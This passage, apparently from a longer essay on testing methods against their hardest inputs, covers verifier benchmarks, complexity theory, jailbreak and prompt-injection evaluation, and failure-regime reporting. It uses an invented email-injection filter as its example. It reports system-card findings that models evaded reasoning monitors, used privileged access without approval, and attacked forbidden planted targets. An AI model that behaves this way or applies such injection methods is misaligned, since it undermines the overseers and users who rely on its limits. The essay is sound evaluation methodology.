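The generator's original problems covered combinations of features systematically, but the filter lost most of that coverage by keeping only the 90 problems on which two particular tools happened to be slow. It also puts those tools at a disadvantage against a new tool that wasn't used in the filtering. In the final comparison, Duong and colleagues allow 900 seconds per problem, and VeriStable proved 48 properties, α,β-CROWN 40 and MN-BaB 20. On the comparison's other, unfiltered benchmarks, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN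 each proved 392, so VeriStable's whole lead over α,β-CROWN in proofs comes from the problems its developers selected.

VeriStable's lead may still be real, since it also far outperformed NeuralSAT, which proved four of the properties and was not used in the filtering. But a fair comparison with α,β-CROWN would need the results on all 608 problems, or a filter that included VeriStable.

Duong and colleagues also excluded problems that no verifier could solve, which seems to be why 51 of the 90 remain in their analysis. VeriStable proved 48, which is 94% of the 51 but 53% of the 90. The excluded problems can't help rank the tools, but they show where all the tools fail.

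### Mapping the cases

Adjusting a single parameter may not be enough when several features affect difficulty together. Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed *instance space analysis* for this situation. They describe each test case by measurable features, project the cases onto a two-dimensional map, and mark the region where each method does well. Empty areas of the map show which kinds of cases a test suite lacks, and test makers can then try to generate them.

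In one use, they reexamined a published comparison of programs for graph coloring, which means coloring the points of a network so that linked points have different colors. The map showed regions where a program did much better or worse than its average. For a verifier, the features might be the share of unsettled neurons and how far the right label's score leads the others on the original picture. A benchmark whose pictures all have large leads would fill only one side of such a map, even if its networks varied widely in size. But the map can show only differences that the chosen features capture. It would have helped little with Gent and Walsh's hardest formula, which no visible feature set apart.

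### Finding circuits

Some interpretability researchers look for *circuits*, small groups of neurons that account for a particular behavior. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of transformers. One of the problems they studied is to find, for a given network and input, a circuit of at most *u* neurons that produces the same output as the whole network.

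This problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. It is also very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable with the number of layers as the parameter, so keeping networks shallow doesn't make it easy. A test maker might otherwise have used depth to set the difficulty, with shallow networks as the easy cases. Many of the problems studied are hard even to approximate.

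Other versions of the problem are easy. Adolfi and colleagues define a *quasi-minimal* circuit as one that reproduces the behavior and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The circuit may also contain superfluous neurons. For a single input, binary search can find such a circuit. The whole network reproduces the behavior and an empty circuit normally doesn't, so if a program removes neurons in a fixed order, some removal must break the behavior. The search finds such a removal in about ten checks for 1,000 neurons. A tool that guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit has no hard region of the same kind.

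Practical circuit-finding tools usually finish quickly, so the danger is a wrong or needlessly large circuit rather than a timeout. Adolfi and colleagues note that current tools often disagree. Tests with known answers could show which tools are right. Researchers could build such tests from the proofs, most of which translate a known hard problem into a question about a network. Manino did something similar for verifiers by turning logic formulas into networks. Nobody seems to have built a test suite for circuit discovery this way yet. Later work that cites these results, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), aims for tools with provable guarantees instead.

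### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but we can't infer from NP-hardness alone which instances are hard or how common they are. Suppose an algorithm takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps on one in 2<sup>n</sup> inputs of size *n*, and *n* steps on the rest. Its worst case is exponential, but its average is about *n* + 1 steps. At *n* = 50, a slow input would come up about once in 10<sup>15</sup> random draws.

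Average-case complexity theory, which Leonid Levin began in 1984, therefore studies a problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs. A test suite has the same two parts. In Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1992), *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, an algorithm with running time T(x) counts as fast on average if, for some δ > 0, the sum

Σ p(x) · T(x)<sup>δ</sup> / |x|

is finite, where p(x) is the probability of input x and |x| is its length. The exponent δ is there because the plain average is unstable. If a slower computer squared the running times in the example above, the average would jump from about *n* to more than 2<sup>n</sup>, although the slow inputs would be as rare as before. With a small enough δ, the algorithm counts as fast on both computers.

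Ben-David and colleagues point out that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might be easy on average for all reasonably simple distributions. They consider this unlikely because it would imply a surprising collapse among much larger complexity classes.

Their theory also explains why encoding a hard problem doesn't make ordinary cases hard. A translation between problems preserves average difficulty only if it doesn't turn common inputs of the first problem into extremely rare inputs of the second. Networks that encode logic formulas are hard to verify, but they are presumably very rare among trained networks. Researchers therefore have to measure how hard a typical image classifier is to verify, because they can infer almost nothing about it from these networks.

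### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Test makers who want to know *how fast* difficulty grows need more than NP-hardness, and until October 2026 they could borrow an estimate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It said that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on the worst formulas with *n* variables. OpenAI's refutation gives an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial times

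2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>.

This exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any constant *c*, but extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the exponent equals *n* at 65,536 variables and falls to half of *n* only at 2<sup>256</sup> (about 10<sup>77</sup>) variables. Szeider showed that the algorithm's actual threshold is far higher.

The refutation removes the support for every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow lists examples in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If the hypothesis were true, for instance, no algorithm could find a *clique* of *k* people who all know one another much faster than by trying every group of *k*. That may still be true without the hypothesis. More than a month later, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody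 knows a significantly faster way to find 300 mutual friends on Facebook than trying every group of 300.

NP-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm is faster than exponential time but far slower than polynomial time, and P versus NP is still open. So an NP-hardness proof is still a good reason to doubt that any method will be fast on every input.

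Measurements of existing tools also remain valid even if a complexity assumption is refuted. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the backtracking technique behind modern SAT solvers. The firmest theoretical support for a test comes from proofs about the method itself, such as the proof that most backtracking solvers need exponentially long searches on certain random problems. Those proofs assume neither the Exponential Time Hypothesis nor P ≠ NP. A test maker who relies on weaker support should name the assumption, so that readers know what to discard if someone refutes it.

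### Methods without a known dial

For most jailbreak defenses, nobody knows a measurable property of a request that predicts whether the defense will fail. An exception is a filter that blocks improbable text. It compares each prompt's probability with a threshold, so fluent prompts, which are more probable, are the hardest for it to catch. But a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has no such threshold that anyone can identify from its design.

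Researchers instead use the attacker's effort as a proxy for difficulty. They may count attempts, as Angell and colleagues did in comparing one answer per request with 10,000. They may also use increasingly strong attackers, as Franco did with static templates, single rewordings and tree search. Reporting the attack success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts is much more informative than reporting a single figure, and requires no theory of why the defense fails.

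However, the effort needed to break a defense also depends on how the attacker searches. If the success rate stops rising after 100 attempts, the remaining requests may be safe, or the attacker may be repeating variations of an idea that doesn't work. The rate also levels off when a gradient attack gets stuck where the gradient is close to zero. Evaluators can partly check whether the attack is the cause by switching to an unrelated one once the rate levels off.

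Another proxy for difficulty is how many other models a prompt has fooled. This has the same weakness as grouping verification tasks by one tool's running time, because it ranks prompts by how hard they were for those particular models to resist.

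## Reporting where a method fails

Harder cases and adjustable difficulty can reveal where a method breaks, but the people who rely on it learn this only if somebody tells them. A method's *failure regime* is the set of conditions under which it fails, or under which its makers expect it to. A failure-regime report puts those conditions next to the results. It has six parts:

1. The claim and its scope, in a form that some result could refute.
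2. The threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a verifier, which may face no attacker, this part describes the networks and time limits instead.
3. The conditions under which the method is known or expected to fail.
4. The cases that the testers left out, with their reasons.
5. Results at each level of difficulty.
6. Unresolved cases, counted separately from successes.

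Suppose a company sells MailGuard, an imaginary filter that blocks prompt injections in emails before an AI assistant reads them. The company tries 1,000 attacks, and 44 get through. (All the numbers are invented.) The usual report would be one sentence: "MailGuard stops 95.6% of prompt injections." A failure-regime report of the same data might look like this:

| Part | MailGuard |
|---|---|
| Claim | Stops at least 98% of published injections in English emails when the attacker has one attempt |
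| Threat model | The attacker wants the assistant to send money or data to the wrong person and can email it. In the hardest test, the attacker also knows how the filter works and sees whether each attempt succeeded |
| Known failure | Injections inside images, because the filter reads only text |
| Expected failures | Injections that read like routine office email; languages other than English |
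| Left out | 50 injections inside images, all of which the filter would have missed |
| Unresolved | 20 attacks where the assistant crashed before anyone could tell whether the attack had worked |

| Attack | Cases | Stopped | Got through | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published injection, one attempt | 900 | 889 | 3 | 8 |
| Reworded as office email, one attempt | 60 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| Adaptive search, up to 100 attempts | 40 | 6 | 27 | 7 |

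The 95.6% figure includes the unresolved attacks among those stopped. Counting them as failures lowers it to 93.6%, and adding the 50 images lowers it to 89.1%. The narrower claim holds even under the strict count, since 889 of 900 is 98.8%. But a customer whose assistant can make payments mostly needs the bottom row, where at least 27 of 40 searches succeeded. That customer should probably have a person approve every payment. The company already had all the numbers, so it could have written the longer report without extra tests.

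### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) covers much of this for designers of image-classifier defenses in a checklist of common mistakes. The checklist starts with a precise threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

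Under the checklist, designers should also plot the attack's success rate against the perturbation budget, extending the plot until the attack always succeeds. They should describe every attack setting and release their code and trained model. The checklist includes the release because the researchers who re-tested the 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. It has no item for recording where designers expect their defense to fail, although a precise threat model would partly show this.

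Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list mechanically. They expect some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy every item, and they note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, fails to satisfy at least one.

Two of the defenses that other researchers broke in 2020 came out after the checklist, yet their designers still made mistakes it covers. One item is to give the attack access to the whole defense, but the designers' attack on Mixup Inference left out the blending. Another is to check that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the attacker may change the picture a lot. The designers of the defense based on error-correcting codes ran this test but took its impossible result as evidence in their favor. Designers who reported adaptive attacks often had a similar problem because they ran the right kind of test with a poor search.

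### Verifiers and undecided cases

Verification researchers are better at reporting unresolved cases, largely because a verifier's output makes them hard to overlook. The tables from the 2026 competition list proofs, counterexamples and incorrect results separately, and a tool gets no points when it runs out of time.

"Unsolved" can mean several things. A verifier that times out might succeed with more time. One that stops and returns "unknown" may have reached the limit of its method, and a crash gives no information about the network. For the eight benchmarks where SuperSimple has no results, a reader can't tell which of these happened.

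Jailbreak tests rarely distinguish refusals from technical faults. Either can produce an empty response to a harmful request, and most scoring rules count both as safe.

### Two system cards from 2026

A *system card* is the document in which an AI developer describes its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains at least five of the six parts:

| Part | GPT-6 Astra |
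|---|---|
| Scope | Jailbreak results are for the model without the product's extra safeguards. Error rates on deliberately hard requests don't estimate error rates in ordinary use |
| Threat model | Includes attackers who adapt to the model's answers over several messages |
| Known failures | The model can sometimes evade monitoring of its written reasoning when told to. It sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval |
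| Left out | Two older prompt-injection tests that recent models had saturated. Also messages between agents working for the same user, which staff had noticed but no test measured |
| Difficulty | Success rates by number of attempts, for both jailbreaks and prompt injections |

In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, averaged over single queries. Gray Swan, a security company, used 1,810 attacks collected in its public competitions and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures don't conflict, but somebody who saw only the 99.79% would underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

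In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted easier targets that they weren't supposed to touch. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI writes that Astra's perfect score doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary, because the test covered only two planted targets in one unusual kind of task. On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits.

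Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a list of corrections dated two days after release. Most fix labels or descriptions, but one changes the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark from "max" to "high". In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports increased uncertainty because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Reporting these incidents is useful because they were failures that came to light outside the planned measurements.

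### Safety cases and driving conditions

Engineers in older industries have reported limits for decades. In aviation and nuclear power, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Some safety cases list *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

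A safety case for letting an assistant read outside emails might cite MailGuard's 889 successes. Two defeaters are that the filter's training data may have included those published attacks and that real attackers will adapt. The company could address the first by testing the filter on newer injections, but the results in its own table confirm the second, so the argument fails unless something else protects the payments. A safety case adds the reasoning that connects the evidence in a failure-regime report to a decision.

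Writing the document doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had left 40% of hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among them. The people responsible had still treated the work as complete.

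Makers of automated vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is built to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The United Nations' first regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, limited these systems to speeds of up to 60 kilometers per hour and to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When a car is about to leave its domain, the system has to hand control to the driver or bring the car to a safe stop, so the stated limit changes what the car does even if the driver has not read about it.

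MailGuard could work the same way by holding back any email that contains an image or isn't in English. But this approach only works for failure conditions that the system can detect. MailGuard has no way to recognize adaptive attacks, because attackers deliberately disguise their injections as ordinary email.

### Whether developers comply and readers notice

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against it, choosing these because they were among the most detailed available. Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include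 giving an example question and stating what would show the conclusions to be wrong. All three reports predate the standard, so the comparison shows what developers reported without it. McCaslin helped write the standard, but the three companies had a chance to dispute the scores.

One of their examples shows why a report should include a test's conditions. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test with one correct choice per question, and both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version that required picking every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden an increase in a dangerous ability. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and the makers hadn't yet published their recommendation, but a reader of the report could not tell how much the format mattered.

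*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, found worse reporting across about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results, outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and developers provided none. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items in the researchers' scheme. The audit covered benchmarks of all kinds. Its automated collection can miss details buried in long documents, so the true figures may be somewhat better. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so there was usually no second report to compare. In about half of the groups where several organizations had used the same metric, their results differed by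 more than the audit's 5% threshold.

Older formats have a similar gap. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that almost all the model cards recommended as good examples discuss biases and performance limits but lack comprehensive risk assessments.

Laws may have more effect than voluntary standards. Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the power to check it. In May, OpenAI published a framework that promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that a watchdog group, the Midas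 Project, found no such tiers for the next three major releases. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking the law, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI is "confident" that it complies, and it did assess the models under a different framework. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a specific promise.

There is little direct evidence about how ordinary readers and reviewers respond to missing information. Ulurmak and Kurban, who were more patient than most readers, took it into account in their survey. They recorded each attack result with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If a paper left these out, they kept only a narrower claim.

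### Objections

Authors can't report failures they haven't found, and a long list of known failures may even make a report look more complete than it is. The report should therefore also describe the search. MailGuard's makers can state that they ran 40 adaptive searches of up to 100 attempts, so readers know that nobody has tried 1,000. They can also list what they never tested, such as other languages. They can report failures that follow from the design, such as missed images, without any search. This won't reveal failures that nobody suspects, but it keeps readers from assuming that untested cases are safe.

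*Disclosure helps attackers.* Carlini and colleagues follow the old cryptographic principle of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. Designers may keep a secret if they can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. MailGuard's inability to read images meets neither, because fixing it requires a new filter and anyone can discover it by sending a picture.

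The objection is stronger for working attack prompts and details about weapons. Publishing a prompt lets people without any skill use it. A report can instead describe the kind of attack and how often it succeeds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also allows developers to withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, that vouches for them. Readers then have to trust that party.

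*REAL ML* (2022), a guide to writing about the limits of machine-learning research, acknowledges that authors fear reviewers will punish them for reporting limitations. It repeats advice from the NeurIPS conference that a paper may be more likely to be rejected if reviewers discover a limitation that the authors left out. That advice is sensible, but it isn't data on what reviewers do.

Reporting a method's limits does offer some protection after publication. Carlini and colleagues' rules say that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model can be useful research but doesn't count as breaking the defense. MailGuard's narrow claim would still hold after an attack hidden in an image, but the claim that it "stops 95.6% of prompt injections" would not.

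This helps authors less during review, when a paper reporting 95.6% competes with one reporting that its defense stopped as few as six of 40 adaptive searches. As long as reporting the hardest results is optional, authors who leave them out will look better. A conference could remove much of that advantage by requiring every paper on a defense to report those results.

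## How much the worst case should count

Requiring authors to report results on the hardest inputs makes sense only if those inputs matter in use. The argument that they do, and that a test suite should therefore include them, has four premises:

1. The method has a hard region.
2. Inputs from that region will come up in use, because attackers look for them, because some process optimizes against the method, or because the method handles so many inputs.
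3. Failing on them is costly.
4. Results on other inputs don't show how the method will do on these.

Each premise is false for some methods.

### A hard region that users seldom meet

People have relied on the simplex method since 1948, even though some inputs are well known to be hard for it. It solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. The limits define a shape with flat sides, and if there is a best solution, one of the corners is a best solution. The method starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better one, using a *pivot rule* to choose the edge.

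In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which this takes exponentially long. The goal is to make x<sub>d</sub> as large as possible, where

0 ≤ x<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1 and εx<sub>j−1</sub> ≤ x<sub>j</sub> ≤ 1 − εx<sub>j−1</sub> for j = 2, …, d.

With three variables and ε = 1/4, the shape is a slightly squashed cube. Suppose the pivot rule always moves the lowest-numbered variable that improves the result:

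| Step | x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9375 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method visits all eight corners, although a single edge leads from the first to the last. With 50 variables, it would visit about 10<sup>15</sup> corners.

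Researchers have found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule. But Bach and Huiberts (2025) point out in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that, in practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to problem size.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed *smoothed analysis* to explain this. An adversary chooses the worst linear program it can, then random noise with standard deviation σ changes every number in the program's limits. They proved that the expected number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of variables, the number of limits and 1/σ. People usually interpret this to mean that small changes ruin the bad examples, so real data will hardly ever match them closely enough to be slow.

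With 100 variables, 1,000 limits and σ = 0.01, their bound comes to about 10<sup>428</sup> steps, ignoring constant factors. Bach and Huiberts's bound for a newer version of the method comes to about 10<sup>8</sup>, and they proved that its dependence on σ is nearly the best possible.

Smoothed analysis doesn't fully explain the method's speed. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, note that in most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the numbers in the limits are nonzero, but the noise makes all of them nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero numbers, Klee and Minty's examples still take exponentially long under one common pivot rule. Real data can also be too precise for the noise to be realistic. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of one limit made the original solution violate it by 150% on average.

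Bach and colleagues therefore studied the software as well as the inputs, reading source code and manuals and interviewing developers. Real solvers rescale the problem, tolerate tiny violations of the limits, and sometimes shift the limits slightly at random. Assuming features like these and some conditions on the input, they proved that the method takes polynomial time on average over its own random choices, so the textbook method's exponential worst case may not occur in the programs people run.

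### An easy problem and a method with hard cases

Linear programming can be solved in polynomial time, even though the textbook simplex method has hard cases. Other algorithms have done this since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic operations in their guarantees grew with the number of digits in the data. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, for which the number of operations doesn't grow with the number of digits.

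On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026) describes both results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Under the conjecture, any two corners of such a shape are joined by a path of edges whose length is at most polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. Each earlier bad example worked only against particular pivot rules, so a better rule might have existed. In the new examples, even the shortest path between some corners is too long, so no pivot rule can make the textbook method polynomial.

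The problem therefore became easier in theory on the same day that the method's worst case became harder to avoid. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects the disproof to have little practical effect. According to an AI system that Huiberts consulted, the smallest counterexample has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions. Real solvers also aren't limited to exact corners.

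The argument about testing therefore holds only if the hard region exists in the method as people run it. The failures of privacy defenses and image classifiers show that it can, because researchers measured them on working implementations. A proof that the underlying problem is hard, or that a simplified version of the method is slow, would not show this.

### Random noise is a poor model of an attacker

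Smoothed analysis gives less reassurance about safety methods when they face an attacker. It assumes that an adversary chooses an input and noise then changes it slightly. If a method's failures are brittle, a little noise in real inputs should prevent them, but an attacker usually chooses the final input after seeing how the system responds.

Suppose a classifier's lead for the right label is a weighted sum of a picture's 3,072 color values, with weights of equal size *w*. Each value may move up or down by ε. An attacker who chooses every direction can lower the lead by 3,072ε*w*. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the lead by about 55ε*w*, since √3,072 ≈ 55. If the lead is 1,000ε*w*, the attacker can reverse it, but random changes would do so less than once in 10<sup>70</sup> tries. A real network isn't a single weighted sum, but gradient attacks exploit the same difference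 between coordinated and random changes.

Noise can protect a method if the defender adds it after the attacker's last move. Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee this way. Simplex software that randomly shifts the limits also adds its own noise rather than relying on noise in the data. But adding noise isn't enough by itself, as the failure of random resizing and padding showed.

### Whether attackers will look for the hard region

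Many security researchers doubt that real attackers behave like the ones in academic tests. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make invisible changes to a picture, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind visible changes. An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses make that easier because they increase errors on unaltered pictures.

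These examples support testing a wider range of attacks while keeping worst-case tests. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defense against small changes to images of handwritten digits with changes of any size to the background alone. The defense's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. Carlini and colleagues agree that resisting tiny changes doesn't make a model secure, but they defend testing for this resistance because a model that lacks it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

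Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no real incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages from a security company whose detector had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the others used tricks that are decades old.

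This evidence has two gaps. Successful evasions may go unreported. The company also supplied only pages on which its detector was unsure, so the sample leaves out any page that the detector confidently passed, which is what a good gradient attack would produce. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

The phishing pages also support part of the argument they seem to undermine. A detector trained on known phishing pages is likely to do worst on pages unlike them, and attackers produced thousands of those without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can run a similar search without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best one. Gradients matter even less with language models, where Rando and colleagues note that people writing prompts by hand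 still found worse failures than automated attacks.

The objection is strongest where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for systems that detect network intrusions, where attackers are also limited in which features of the traffic they can change. Even when attackers can send queries, published attacks may be weaker than they look. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks with published success rates above 95% are less effective against real cloud services, and attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers tested them.

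Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's coauthors, proposes a compromise in a separate section of their paper. It is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is, so testers should estimate how often attackers appear. If a share *q* of inputs comes from attackers, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − *q*) · (ordinary accuracy) + *q* · (accuracy under attack).

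A defense that lowers ordinary accuracy by *a* points and raises accuracy under attack by *b* points is worth using when *q*, the weight given to accuracy under attack, exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). For one published defense, this break-even point was 7.1%, the same as for a defense that loses three points of ordinary accuracy and gains 39 under attack.

This makes the disagreement much more concrete, but *q* is hard to estimate and varies with how much attackers could profit. A weak filter in front of an assistant that can send money will attract more of them than the same filter in front of a recipe chatbot. The gain *b* also depends on the attack used to measure it. The 7.1% came from a ten-step attack, and if a stronger one reduced the defense's advantage, the break-even point would rise.

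Inputs from the hard region can also come up when nobody is trying to cause harm. When developers train a model against a monitor, as in the experiment with loan applications, the training favors whatever gets past the monitor. It therefore amounts to a search for the monitor's weaknesses, much like an attack. Even without such training, very rare failures will occur at a large enough scale.

### What a failure costs

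When a simplex solver gets stuck, its user notices the delay and can stop the program or try another algorithm. Failures of safety methods vary much more in what they cost:

| Failure | Who bears the cost | Can somebody undo it? | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses a harmless request | The user | Usually, by rewording the request | Average refusal rate |
| A model reveals that a patient's record was in its training data | The patient | No | Risk to the most exposed person |
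| An AI agent causes a catastrophe | Many people who never used the agent | No | Chance of even one failure over all uses |

An average is usually enough for refusals, because the harms are small and add up. It is misleading if the refusals fall mostly on one group, such as nurses who ask about drug overdoses. An average is a poor guide for privacy leaks, because keeping other patients safe does not compensate the one whose record leaks.

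For catastrophes, the number of uses matters as much as the failure rate. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a system handles a million requests. It wrongly refuses 1% of them, and each wrong refusal costs $1, for a total of $10,000. It also has a one-in-a-billion chance per request of an accident that costs $100 billion. The chance of at least one accident is about 0.1%, so the expected cost is $100 million, or 10,000 times the cost of the refusals. No random test of practical size could show that the accident rate is as low as one in a billion.

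The weakness of this reasoning is that a severe enough imagined accident will outweigh everything else, however far-fetched it is. Testers therefore need evidence that a failure of the method could actually lead to the accident. A jailbreak filter that misses one request has not caused a catastrophe if the model can't provide the answer or a person has to approve the next step. The relevant harm is what remains after all other safeguards, allowing for the possibility that the same attack defeats several of them.

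Protecting against the worst case also has drawbacks. Rando and colleagues note that a model that refuses everything can be perfectly safe but useless. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign classifier is better if it resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

### When results on easy cases carry over

The remaining premise, that results elsewhere don't predict what happens in the hard region, is sometimes false. For adversarially trained image classifiers, for example, AutoAttack gives almost the same result as the best known attack. Gilmer and colleagues also cite a mathematical result for one artificial dataset, where a network's average error rate limits how far a typical input can be from the nearest error. Networks trained on this dataset came close to the limit, so their average error rate was a good guide to their robustness.

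But that result is not reassuring, because an attacker could reliably find errors even in a network whose average error rate was below one in 100 million. Nobody has shown that such a tight relationship holds for real images.

Easy tests predict failure on hard tests better than they predict success. A jailbreak defense that fails against old prompts will also fail against an adaptive attacker, who can reuse them, but stopping those prompts is much weaker evidence that it will stop the attacker. Approving a method based on easy tests therefore requires evidence that easy and hard results agree for methods of the same kind. Such evidence exists for adversarial training, but not for designs such as dummy classes.

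### Judging a method only by its worst inputs

A test suite can also make a method look worse than it is. This happens when nearly all the cases are hard for the method and someone uses the result to support a claim about ordinary use.

Bach and Huiberts call the worst-case results for the simplex method "misleading" because they give such a poor picture of its speed in practice. The textbook method would score zero on a test suite of Klee and Minty's examples with 50 variables, since it would finish none of them in a reasonable time. Ranking algorithms by their worst-case guarantees would favor the polynomial-time ones, yet all linear programming software still includes the simplex method. The worst-case theorems are correct, but they don't show that the method is slow on the problems people usually solve.

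This mistake can do harm in safety work too. A developer might discard a cheap filter because determined experts can beat it, even though it stops thousands of careless attackers a day. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defenses which work only against attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because such attackers are more common. A developer who keeps the filter should claim only that it stops those attackers.

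### When an average-case suite is enough

Even if all four premises hold, a developer doesn't always have to test the method on its hard region. If the system holds back inputs that the method can't handle, as MailGuard could with images, the developer only has to test whether the system recognizes those inputs reliably.

In other cases, testing on typical inputs is enough if these conditions hold:

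- The test cases come from the same population as the inputs in use, and somebody keeps checking that they still do.
- Nobody gains by choosing inputs that make the method fail, and no training process optimizes against it.
- Failures are noticeable, cheap and reversible, and they don't keep falling on the same people.
- The suite is large enough to rule out any failure rate that would matter at the expected number of uses.
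- The claim is about average performance.

A company that uses a simplex solver to plan its own deliveries can meet all five. Its problems resemble those it solved last month, nobody benefits from slowing the solver down, and a late plan is a nuisance. If the company opens the solver to the public, an outsider could submit problems designed to tie up its computers. A time limit on each job would reduce the harm, but the company should then test that limit on the hardest problems it can build.

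A filter that protects an assistant with access to payments fails the second and third conditions, since thieves gain by getting past it and may keep the money. A privacy defense fails the third, because a leak is permanent and harms the people whose records are most unusual. For both, average performance on typical cases is useful for comparing versions during development, but it can't justify relying on the method.
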